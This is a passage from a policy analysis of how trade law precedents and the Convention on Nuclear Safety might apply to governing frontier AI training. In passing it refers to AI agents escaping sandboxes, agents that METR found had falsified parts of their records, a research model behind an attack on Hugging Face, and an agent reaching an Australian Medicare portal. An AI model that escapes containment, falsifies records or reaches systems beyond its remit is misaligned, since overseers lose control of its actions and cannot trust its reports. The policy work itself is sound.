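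Which laws cover a model that never leaves its developer depends mostly on where it is developed. No European or Chinese rule in the table reaches a model that an American company trains separately, uses only at home and never offers abroad. If that company is in California, SB 53 covers the model from the start of training. SB 53 requires little, but California could demand more because the company's offices, staff and executives are within its reach. An importing state mostly cannot regulate this early stage unless the developer wants something from it, whereas the state where development takes place can.

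### Developers who want the European market

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell in Europe, and a company cannot train the same model carefully for Europeans and carelessly for everyone else. If the European Commission made them contain their models properly from the pre-training run onwards, people in Australia would be safer as well. A large enough importer could in effect regulate AI development worldwide, and OpenAI's notification suggests that this has begun.

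The best argument for relying on import rules is that developers would lose business by leaving a market. It is quite strong for today's leading American developers, but a developer that serves only its home market, a government or itself would lose nothing. The EU has some 450 million people, many of them rich enough to pay for AI services, but a country the size of New Zealand could not expect a company to change how it trains its models to keep customers there. Smaller importers would have to rely on the EU, whose law requires providers to deal with risks to the EU.

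Timing also weakens the argument. A company that trains a model for its own use can decide a year later whether to offer it in Europe. If it does, it should have been managing the risks all along, but EU regulators may not have known the model existed, and it may already have escaped its sandbox. The company may also sell an older model in Europe while keeping its most capable one off the market there. Whether the Act then covers the newer model depends on the unsettled questions about internal deployment and shared pre-training runs.

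## Trade disputes: making market access depend on how a model was trained

The EU can regulate training in California only because the developer wants to sell in Europe. Any importing country could likewise try to refuse models whose developers were careless in training them. This would be a process rule, because it would depend on how the developer made the model, even if the finished model behaved well. Governments have fought over process rules since the early 1990s, mostly in disputes about animals.

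### The objection to process rules

Two tins of tuna can be identical even if one crew drowned dolphins to catch the fish and the other did not. The dolphin deaths do not harm the person who eats the tuna. Refusing the tuna because of those deaths is like country B, in the chicken example, refusing A's clean chicken because A's farms pollute a river in A.

Exporters object that a country with a large market could impose its laws on people who never voted for them. They add that a government that wanted to protect its own producers could always find a foreign production method to object to. Supporters reply that buyers finance the harm, and that a country which restricts only its own producers may simply move the harm abroad. Howse, a trade lawyer, called the legality of trade restrictions that protect the environment the "most fundamental and divisive issue" in the WTO's environmental debate.

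Annex 1 of the TBT Agreement defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document on "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". Whether a rule about production qualifies depends largely on the word "related". A rule that slaughterhouses must chill meat quickly is related to the product because it changes the meat. A rule that tuna must be caught without harming dolphins does not change the tuna, so many lawyers think it falls outside the agreement unless it concerns labels, which the next sentence of the definition covers separately. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2003), a United Nations training course, lists such rules among the questions about the agreement's scope.

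Rules outside the TBT Agreement must still comply with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that is now part of WTO law. The GATT forbids most import bans and requires states to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. The exceptions in Article XX, set out in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, include measures "necessary to protect public morals" and those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) adds measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", if the state also restricts its own production or consumption.

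Every exception is subject to an opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau. A state may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", or that disguises a restriction on trade. A state can therefore lose even if its purpose is on the list.

### Tuna and dolphins, 1991 and 1994

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and boats that net the tuna trap the dolphins too. The United States banned tuna from any country that could not prove it met American standards of dolphin protection. The ban covered Mexico and countries such as Italy and Japan through which Mexican tuna reached American shops.

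Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel found against the United States. It held that the treaty requires a comparison of products, and that dolphin deaths do not affect tuna as a product. It also held that the treaty's exceptions did not cover measures to protect animals outside the importing state's jurisdiction. According to the WTO, the panel worried that any country could otherwise ban imports "merely because the exporting country has different environmental, health and social policies". On a narrower point, the panel objected that the United States calculated Mexico's limit on dolphin deaths from the American fleet's record in the same period, so Mexico could not know in advance whether it was complying.

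The European Union then brought its own case, and a second panel reported in 1994. The panel accepted that a state may sometimes protect animals beyond its borders, but held that the exceptions do not cover a measure that works only by forcing other countries to change their policies. A ban on carelessly trained models would fail this test, because its whole purpose is to change what foreign developers do.

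Neither report became binding. Under the old GATT rules, all members had to agree to adopt a report. Mexico did not press for adoption of the first, and the United States held up the second. Meanwhile, environmental critics asked governments to write protection for environmental laws into the trade treaties. Governments did little or nothing, as Knox recounts in *Judicial Resolution of Trade/Environment Conflicts*, so the question went back to the tribunals.

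### Shrimp and turtles, 1998 and 2001

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, a grid that lets turtles out through a flap. The United States required these devices on its own boats, and a 1989 law banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles to a comparable degree. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In a 1998 dispute over sea turtles, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, abandoned the reasoning of the tuna cases. It held that a measure can qualify for an exception even if it requires exporting countries to adopt a policy chosen by the importing country, because otherwise most of the exceptions would be useless. It also read "exhaustible natural resources" in the light of present-day concerns, so that the phrase covered living turtles as well as minerals. It declined to decide whether a state may protect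 resources entirely outside its territory, since all five turtle species occurred in American waters and it considered that a sufficient connection.

The United States still lost under the chapeau. Its officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. They turned away shrimp caught with the right device if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. They had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants before the ban. They also gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt, but gave the Asian countries about four months.

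The United States kept its law but changed how it applied it. It agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, admitted shrimp caught with the device in uncertified countries, and opened talks in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that the ban was still illegal without a finished agreement. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that serious negotiation in good faith was enough, since a duty to reach agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto.

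This outcome was unpopular in some exporting countries. Isher Judge Ahluwalia, who directed the Indian research institute ICRIER, wrote in her foreword to Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, that the tribunals were taking over a matter that governments should negotiate, and that this hurt countries without the money and expertise to argue such cases.

### Seals, 2014

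In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans found commercial seal hunts cruel. It made an exception for products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained.

In 2014 the WTO Appellate Body held that the EU's ban on seal products did not set product characteristics, rejecting the panel's reason for calling it a technical regulation. The ban depended on who had hunted the seal and why. The Appellate Body did not decide whether such conditions could count as "related" processes under Annex 1 of the TBT Agreement. Under the GATT, it accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. This was a significant concession to process rules, since the hunts did no physical harm to anyone in Europe.

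The defence again failed on the chapeau. Greenland's Inuit could use the exception in practice, but Canada's Inuit mostly could not, and the EU had done little to help them. The rules were also vague enough that a largely commercial hunt might have qualified as a traditional one. The EU tightened the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

The outcome of a later dispute about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna also depended on whether the rules were even-handed. WTO tribunals found that the US rules were stricter in the waters where Mexicans fished than elsewhere. The United States then adjusted the rules to the risk in each fishing area and won in 2018.

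*WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel 2022) counts 48 attempts to use the general exceptions for goods and services, two of which succeeded. Rangel works for Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of trade law. The count is a fair warning, but process rules are less hopeless than it suggests. The United States and the EU both lost their cases, fixed the unfair parts of their rules and kept restricting the trade.

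The tribunals have also become weaker. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can often stall the case by appealing to a body with no judges.

### The ozone treaty and the carbon charge

The rules on tuna, shrimp and seals each came from a single importer, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put trade restrictions into a treaty. Article 4 required the parties to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to ban exports to them. The parties then extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

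Article 4 also required the parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. This would have been a pure process rule, and in 1993 the parties decided it was not feasible. A customs officer can detect the gas in a refrigerator, but a cleaned circuit board carries almost no trace of the solvent.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Protocol. The trade restrictions probably helped, because staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. But from the early 1990s a fund paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create it. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes. Nobody can say how much of the change Article 4 alone caused. In the 2000s, the WTO noted that no government had yet challenged a trade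 measure taken under an environmental treaty. Its environment committee preferred such treaties to one country's attempts to change another's policies.

The EU's carbon border charge depends on how a product was made, and the EU imposed it without a treaty. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the greenhouse gases released in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Steel looks the same however much coal went into it, so the EU relies on accredited verifiers who check the foreign plant. If an importer has no verified figures, the EU applies default ones.

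There are early signs that the EU's carbon border charge is influencing policy abroad. In 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading, and China extended its own trading scheme to steel, cement and aluminium. Both countries had other reasons too, and the charge is too new for anyone to measure its effect. A known weakness is that a company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing total emissions. Russia opened a WTO complaint against the charge in May 2025.

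### A training rule under the law on goods

Suppose Brazil bars any frontier model whose developer skipped specified safety evaluations during training or failed to protect the weights from theft, even though it has found nothing wrong with the model itself.

Goods rules apply most clearly when the model arrives inside a product, such as a car or a robot. Whether they apply to downloaded weights is uncertain, and *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT framework at all among the remaining challenges. If they do apply, the two requirements in Brazil's rule would be treated differently. The evaluation requirement is arguably "related" to the product, because without evaluations nobody has looked for faults that the customer may later meet. The requirement to protect the model against theft is not related, since a well-guarded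 copy and a badly guarded one are identical files, so Brazil would have to defend that requirement under the GATT.

Brazil would probably rely on the exception for human life and health. A risk shared by the whole world fits this exception fairly well. The turtles in the shrimp dispute only passed through American waters, but a worldwide disaster that started elsewhere would kill people in Brazil. Brazil would be protecting its own population, so the unsettled question of whether a state may protect life abroad would hardly arise. Brazil would not need an agreed probability of disaster either. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body allowed states to describe a health risk without putting a number on it, and to rely on respected scientists who were in the minority. However, asbestos had already killed many people by then, while catastrophic AI risk is still a forecast.

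The requirement that a health measure be "necessary" is a bigger obstacle. The turtle rule only had to relate to conservation, but an import ban defended on health grounds will usually pass only if it contributes materially to protecting health. If Brazil refuses a model and the American developer carries on as before, the risk to Brazilians from training and testing is unchanged. The exporter's lawyers could use the economics of weakest-link goods to make this argument.

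Brazil's best answer comes from a dispute over its own ban on retreaded tyres, which the Appellate Body decided in 2007. The Appellate Body accepted that some problems need several measures working together, and that the results take time to appear. It gave global warming as an example. A Brazilian ban that was part of a joint effort with the EU, Japan and others would be easier to defend than one Brazil imposed alone, and more likely to work.

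Brazil could invoke national security instead. The GATT's security exception gives states much freedom to restrict trade, but mainly during war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel ruled that tribunals may check whether such an emergency exists.

Brazil would then have to satisfy the chapeau. The shrimp and seal rulings suggest what that would take:

| Condition | What it would require of a rule on training |
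|---|---|
| Flexibility | Accept other tests and safeguards that protect as well as Brazil's own |
| Even-handedness | Bind Brazilian developers, including public laboratories, and give all countries the same time to adapt |
| Attention to the individual case | Admit a careful developer even if its home country has no AI law |
| Negotiation | Make serious offers to the United States and China first, without having to reach agreement |

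The flexibility condition brings back equivalence, but Brazil would ask whether the foreign safeguards protect everyone exposed to the training run, not only whether the product is safe for Brazilian customers.

### The same rule under the law on services

Most customers use a model over the network, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is usually the more natural treaty to apply. It is less demanding, because a country must open a sector and treat foreign suppliers like its own only where it has promised to. At least 77 countries have made promises about data processing, but an AI service may belong to another category. A model that diagnoses skin cancer is probably a medical service, and a country that has promised nothing on medicine could keep it out. Even then, the country generally may not favour suppliers from one foreign state over those from another.

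Process rules are also common in services. Nobody can inspect an operation before buying it, so governments license surgeons according to their training and methods. Requiring developers to run certain tests resembles this kind of licensing. If Brazil has opened the relevant sector, the legal danger is an outright ban, which can count as a quota of zero. The Appellate Body treated American restrictions on online gambling that way in 2005. A condition that any serious developer can meet should be safer, though there is little case law.

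If the rule does break a promise, Brazil must again show that it is necessary to protect life or health. The GATS has no exception for natural resources, but it has one for public order, which applies only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A credible risk of mass deaths would seem to meet that standard, and Brazil's difficulty would again be showing that its refusal reduces the risk.

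### Recital 106: a process rule for AI

The EU already has a rule of this kind for AI, but it concerns copyright. European law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting these opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this duty to training outside the EU. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in Europe by applying "lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

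*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) argues that the recital cannot do this. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and copyright law applies to copying in the country where it happens. Quintais borrows an example from another scholar, Peukert, in which a company lawfully trains a model in Japan and then offers it in Europe. The company has probably infringed no copyright, so Quintais thinks it would be unreasonable to penalise it. Some scholars would apply the duty only if the company copied from servers in the EU, but he points out that websites keep copies on servers in many places. The think tank that published his policy brief had funding from Meta and Google, although he declares his academic independence.

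Defenders treat the recital as a condition of market entry, like any other product requirement. This is a convincing account of what the legislators wanted, because refusing to admit a model is not the same as applying European copyright law in Japan. But Quintais is right that the binding article does not contain the condition. Legislators who want a safety rule about how models are trained should put it in a binding article.

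A safety rule would also be easier to defend in a trade dispute than a rule based on copyright or fair competition. Article XX has no exception for fair competition between companies. It lets states enforce their own copyright laws, but that exception would not help if European copyright law does not cover copying in Japan.

Courts have not settled the matter. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright applies to Google's chatbot. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its claim that the model was an illegal import, because the model did not store copies of the photographs. That month a Munich court ruled against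 OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and so still contained copies of them.

Reformers also disagree about whether EU copyright law should apply to training outside the EU. According to Quintais, earlier drafts of the EU's Code of Practice suggested that signatories would follow European copyright rules abroad, but the third draft no longer mentioned Recital 106. In early 2026, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for EU copyright law to cover every generative model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

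### Inspecting a process abroad

Getty's difficulty would be worse for a safety regulator. A Brazilian official can test a finished model for harmful answers but can't tell from those answers whether the sandbox was sound or who could have copied the weights.

The tuna dispute shows that governments can check how tuna is caught at sea. More than 130,000 dolphins died in the eastern Pacific fishery in 1986, and fewer than 4,000 in 1993. American canners had stopped buying tuna from boats that set nets on dolphins, and the embargo added to the pressure. But in 1992 the fishing nations, including Mexico, agreed to limit dolphin deaths and put an observer on every large boat. The observers could report how the tuna was caught, which nobody could have learned from the tins, and they were aboard because the fishing nations had consented.

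A developer might agree to inspection to gain access to a market, as foreign drug factories do when they admit American inspectors. A drug factory is still running when inspectors arrive, but a training run is over by the time the developer applies to sell the model. Inspectors would then have only the developer's records, and METR's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of their records. To observe the training, inspectors would have to be inside the company before it had applied to any foreign regulator.

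### Developers who stay away

Under the American embargo, Mexican boats could still catch tuna and sell it at home. Similarly, a training rule in Brazil does not affect a model that nobody offers to Brazilians. Nobody offered them the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Brazil could instead apply its rule to companies, refusing all of a company's products if it trained any model without the required safeguards. This would cover OpenAI's unreleased models, because OpenAI sells others. It would be harder to defend under the chapeau, since the Appellate Body objected when the United States turned away properly caught shrimp because of where the boats had fished. Brazil could reply that the danger comes from the company's laboratory, and that sales of a carefully trained product still fund careless work there. No tribunal has considered that argument. Even if it succeeded,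 the rule would put no pressure on a military laboratory or a company that serves only its home market, because neither has sales in Brazil to lose.

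## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: national responsibility under international review

Import rules give a state no power over a foreign developer that sells nothing there. Nuclear power posed the same problem decades earlier. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Sweden had bought nothing from the plant, so no product rule could have protected it. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed the contamination two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

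Within months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance afterwards. A treaty on preventing accidents took longer. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asked for proposals in 1991. Experts met seven times between 1992 and early 1994, and a diplomatic conference adopted their text, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), in June 1994. It took effect in October 1996.

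### What each state promises

The Convention leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Its preamble acknowledges that accidents can cross borders, but calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" that commits states to general principles instead of detailed standards. A good argument for leaving responsibility with states is that only a national regulator can inspect a plant every week and order it to close, and that a government that could blame an international agency for an accident might take less care.

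The main duties are:

- **Law:** Under Article 7, a state must license its plants, inspect them, enforce the rules and forbid anyone to run a plant without a licence.
- **Regulator:** Article 8 requires a regulator with enough authority, expertise and money. The state must separate it effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy.
- **Operator:** Article 9 places the main responsibility for safety on the company that holds the licence.
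- **Old plants:** Under Article 6, a state must upgrade unsafe plants where reasonably practicable or else plan to close them. It may take energy needs and economic effects into account when deciding how soon.
- **Neighbours:** Article 16 requires a state to give nearby countries the information they need for emergency planning. Article 17 requires it to consult them about new plants that could affect them.

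Neighbours have no veto. Austria, which has no nuclear power, objected for years to the Czech plant at Temelín, and the plant is running.

Under Article 31, the convention could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with a working reactor. An AI treaty could use a similar clause so that careful states would not be bound while the United States or China stayed out.

### How the review works

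States report to one another on how they carry out these duties. The procedure is in the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), which the parties have since revised. For the latest review, in 2026, it went as follows:

1. In September 2024, the parties divided themselves into seven country groups. Each group mixed countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none.
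2. By 1 September 2025, each party had to submit a national report on its own plants, laws and regulator.
3. By 15 December, any party could put written questions to any other.
4. By 16 March 2026, the parties had to answer them in writing.
5. From 13 April, the country groups met in Vienna. Each party presented its report and took further questions, and the group then agreed on a review of that country.
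6. In the second week, all the parties met to hear the groups' findings, comment on them and adopt a public summary.

The country groups adopt their reviews by consensus, and the state under review belongs to the group, so that state can hold out for milder wording. Article 27 keeps the debates confidential. The IAEA publishes the national reports 90 days after the meeting, but any state can object to publishing its own.

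According to *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a statement by the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, everyone present at the 2026 review meeting agreed that Lithuania was meeting its obligations. The public summary gives totals for the whole meeting, such as 164 "challenges" and 57 "suggestions". It does not list which countries received them, though it does name the countries that sent no report.

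The Convention has no penalty for running an unsafe plant. Analysgruppen's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2006), a Swedish background note, says that it also has no international inspectors and relies on the review to exert professional pressure. If states disagree about what the treaty requires, they must consult one another at a meeting under Article 29. A majority of the parties can call an extraordinary meeting, but that meeting cannot issue orders.

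### Who takes part

Participation is high, but a minority of states neglect their duties in every round. The figures for 2026 and 2023 come from the *Summary Report* (2026) and *Summary Report* (2023) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The 2023 meeting replaced one that the pandemic had prevented.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 81 | 87 |
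| Sent no report | 8 | 13 |
| Sent a report late | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions from all parties | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions that received no answer | 72 | 79 |

The parties concluded in 2026 that incomplete participation makes the review less effective. But none of the 13 countries that sent no report, or the 11 that did not attend, has a nuclear power plant. Nearly all countries with plants take part, and they answer almost every question. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, sent its report late, and Mexico, which has two reactors, asked no questions.

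Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has never joined the Convention. Nothing in the Convention puts pressure on states to join, whereas the ozone treaty pressured non-members by restricting trade with them.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. Japan had been a party to the Convention from the start, and its reports had gone through four review meetings. Yet its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Article 8 requires effective separation between regulation and promotion. The plant's operator had also admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records. The reviews had not led to a more independent regulator, which Japan created in 2012 after the accident.

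Nearly all the parties with nuclear plants quickly reassessed how the plants would cope with extreme events, and at an extraordinary meeting in 2012 the parties tightened the guidance for reports. In December 2013, Switzerland went further and proposed amending Article 18, which deals with design. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) of the conference on the proposal, the amendment would have required states to design plants so that even an accident would not cause long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same objective to existing plants when looking for improvements.

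In 2014, two thirds of the parties voting wanted a conference on the amendment. Article 32 would have let that conference adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of all the parties, but the participants chose to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). According to a European diplomat in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*, the opponents saw it as a matter of national sovereignty.

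In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding and whose principles guide states only "as appropriate". New plants are to meet an objective close to the Swiss one. For existing plants, states promise regular assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, which adds little to what Article 6 already required.

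ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement by the Swiss regulator, called the result a success. That is generous, but the amendment also had a serious weakness. It would have taken effect only once three quarters of the parties (58 of 77) had ratified it, and then only for those parties. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, wanted to avoid this two-speed system. The Declaration applied to everyone at once, and the parties agreed to report on it. By 2023, all but one of the countries with operating plants had done so, and the exception explained its position in person. But the countries write these reports themselves, and no outsider verifies them.

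### War at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and the Ukrainian regulator can no longer enter the site. EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement for 26 EU states and Euratom (the European atomic energy community), lists ten articles of the convention that Russia is preventing Ukraine from fulfilling. ENSREG and WENRA's *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026), by two groups of European regulators, warns that Zaporizhzhia and other sites have repeatedly lost all outside power, and that plants are not designed to run on emergency generators for long.

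According to the summary of the 2023 review meeting, one party could only partly meet its obligations because of armed conflict. In the *Joint Statement* published by the Canadian regulator (CNSC, 2023), 41 parties regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussion of a nuclear plant's seizure. They could not change the summary because the parties, including Russia, adopt it by consensus.

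In 2026, Russia included the plant in its own national report, as if it were Russian. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) asked the meeting to reject this, arguing that a state could undermine the whole review by reporting on a plant it neither lawfully owns nor regulates. The summary recorded that one party had lost control of an installation through armed conflict, without naming either country, and noted in a footnote that some parties disagreed about the reporting. The United States had joined the 2023 statement but did not join the EU's in 2026. A month earlier, it had declined to support an IAEA resolution on Russian attacks that endangered Ukrainian plants, according to Bellona (2026), an environmental group that follows the Russian nuclear industry.

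The Convention's drafters did not intend it to stop an army, and no safety treaty could. The IAEA has done more by keeping its own staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant and holding direct talks with Russia. Atommedia's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026), a Russian industry account, describes the thirteenth round of these talks, in July. The dispute still matters for AI. If two governments claimed jurisdiction over the same developer, or one denied that the review covered a military project, the other parties to a similar treaty could only issue statements.

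### Operators who inspect each other

Companies that run nuclear plants separately review one another's plants, in more depth than governments review each other. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It sends teams of engineers from other companies to a plant, where they spend a couple of weeks watching the staff work and then report privately to the operator. According to WANO (2019), its first reviews of plants that had not yet started operating were in 2004, at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine. After Fukushima, WANO began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six.

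The American model for this is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO grades each plant, and chief executives hear the results in front of their peers. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs an operator money as well as hurting its reputation. INPO also helped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Links with WANO are looser. WANO asked to observe the parties' 2023 meeting and was invited, but did not attend.

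WANO does not guarantee safety either, since Fukushima's operator was a member.

### Has it made plants safer?

The Convention's contribution to safety is very hard to measure. Almost every country with reactors has joined, so there is no good comparison group. Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer during the 1980s, before the Convention existed, so later improvements may partly continue an older trend.

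Severe accidents are too rare to show whether the Convention has made reactors safer. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 8,000 reactor-years when it took effect, with two famous meltdowns, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They have run for about 13,000 since, with one such accident, at Fukushima. The accident rate has fallen by about 70 percent, but if the underlying risk had not changed, we would expect about three accidents in the later period, and there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no more than one. Even if the risk has fallen, nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the Convention and how much to WANO, better equipment or stricter national regulators.

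The convention's reviews have produced thousands of written answers and a steady exchange of advice between regulators, which probably helps, but they failed to correct an obvious defect in Japan.

### Proposals to copy the nuclear model

Several people have suggested nuclear institutions as a model for AI, though they rarely mean the Convention alone. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that AI far beyond human ability would probably need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect developers and require audits. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, also recommends learning from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety, which it credits with "rigorous inspections" and a balance between enforcement and cooperation. For the inspections, however, it cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims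 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it cites the Convention on Nuclear Safety for peer review.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a closer precedent for AI inspections, but it requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept them. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and they include the United States and China, the most likely hosts of frontier AI training. Critics of the analogy also object that inspectors can weigh uranium, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

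Blomquist and colleagues, who draw on nuclear safety among other fields, raise a concern that applies more directly to the Convention. They want broad cooperation on AI safety, but not at the expense of holding the leading developers and their governments accountable. In a meeting of 98 countries, most of which have no nuclear plants, it can easily happen that every country reports but none is held accountable for much.

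On the other hand, countries without AI developers have little say at present, and a review would give them more. Ukraine sent other parties 276 written questions in the 2026 round. Under a similar AI treaty, Australia could have asked the United States in writing how American developers contain their models during tests, and whether anyone had checked past runs for escapes. The American government would have been under pressure to find out.

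### Reactors and frontier models compared

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries involved | 37 parties with plants, including closed ones and some under construction | Two likely hosts |
| Technical standards | IAEA standards, refined over decades | No agreed test of whether a sandbox is good enough |
| Facilities | Easy to see, and their purpose is known | Large data centres are easy to see, but not what runs in them |
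| Military use | Mostly in separate reactors, which the treaty leaves out | The same model can serve soldiers and civilians |
| Secrecy | Operators share lessons from accidents and near misses | Developers guard their methods from competitors |
| Speed of change | A plant runs for decades | A leading model may be out of date within a year |
| Interest in others' safety | An accident anywhere hurts the whole industry | Similar, but carelessness can also help a company win |

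International review suits nuclear power better than AI in nearly every respect except the number of countries involved, since two governments can question each other far more thoroughly than 98 can.

The lack of standards would be a serious problem for reviewers. A nuclear regulator who reads that a plant has two emergency generators can compare this with an international standard and with dozens of similar plants, but a reviewer who reads that an AI developer has "robust containment" has nothing to compare it with. National regulation of AI is also less developed, since Article 7 requires every state to license its nuclear plants, while none of the AI laws discussed above requires a licence to train a frontier model. An AI treaty that copied Article 7 would therefore be much more demanding than one that copied only the review.

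The Convention's duties towards other countries apply to those "in the vicinity" of a plant. For AI, these duties would also need to cover all countries, because an AI agent in an American data centre reached the Medicare portal in Australia.

The Convention covers only civil, land-based power plants. Governments could accept the exclusion of military reactors because a submarine's reactor is a different machine from the one that supplies a city. If an AI treaty exempted military work, a government could classify its most capable model as military and still use it for other purposes.

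Article 21 allows up to three years between review meetings, and the next is due in April 2029. If the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI has estimated, it will grow about 35-fold in three years. A project that began just after one national report would not appear until the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay that long can undo mutual restraint. To avoid this, states would have to report several times a year or let outsiders see the work as it happened.

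The difference in incentives between nuclear operators and AI developers may matter most. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its reactors, although they had no connection with the accident. Every operator therefore has reason to worry about the least safe one, and few gain a market by cutting corners, because most sell electricity only in their own region. This is close to the situation Hirshleifer described, in which nobody profits from being the weakest link. AI developers have some of the same fear, and Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's accident, much as a nuclear operator would after an accident elsewhere. But they also compete for a prize, and an engineer from a rival company who watched a training run for two weeks would learn things worth a great deal of money.

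### The state that does not want to improve

Review without enforcement works best for states that want to be careful but don't know how. Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye are building their first nuclear plants, and the Convention gives their regulators free criticism from people with decades of experience. If a third country began to train frontier models, its officials might benefit in the same way. Publicity can also help a regulator that is losing an argument with its own government.

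Review may mainly reduce risks that are already low. Suppose a review halved the risk from each of the ten careful developers in the earlier example, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, but left the careless one at 5 percent. The total risk would fall only from about 5.9 percent to 5.5 percent.

Four parties to the Convention closed Soviet-designed reactors in return for money or EU membership, though the Convention's reviews may have helped to show which reactors were worst. Lithuania had two reactors of the Chernobyl type at Ignalina, which supplied most of its electricity. The European Union made their closure a condition of membership and paid much of the cost, and Lithuania shut the last one in 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia closed older Soviet reactors of another type on similar terms. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, after the leading industrial countries had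 promised money. Russia, which was not trying to join the EU, modified its reactors of the Chernobyl type and still runs several. A US or Chinese government that was careless about AI risk would be in Russia's position, because other countries have no comparable offer to make it.

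## Aviation and money laundering: judging states instead of products

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states report to one another, but a state that supervises its plants badly faces no penalty. Governments have been stricter in civil aviation and anti-money-laundering, where experts judge how well a state supervises its own companies, and a state that fails loses business abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes the same approach for AI. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify that a state's oversight meets a shared standard, instead of certifying firms or products.

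### Airlines and their home regulators

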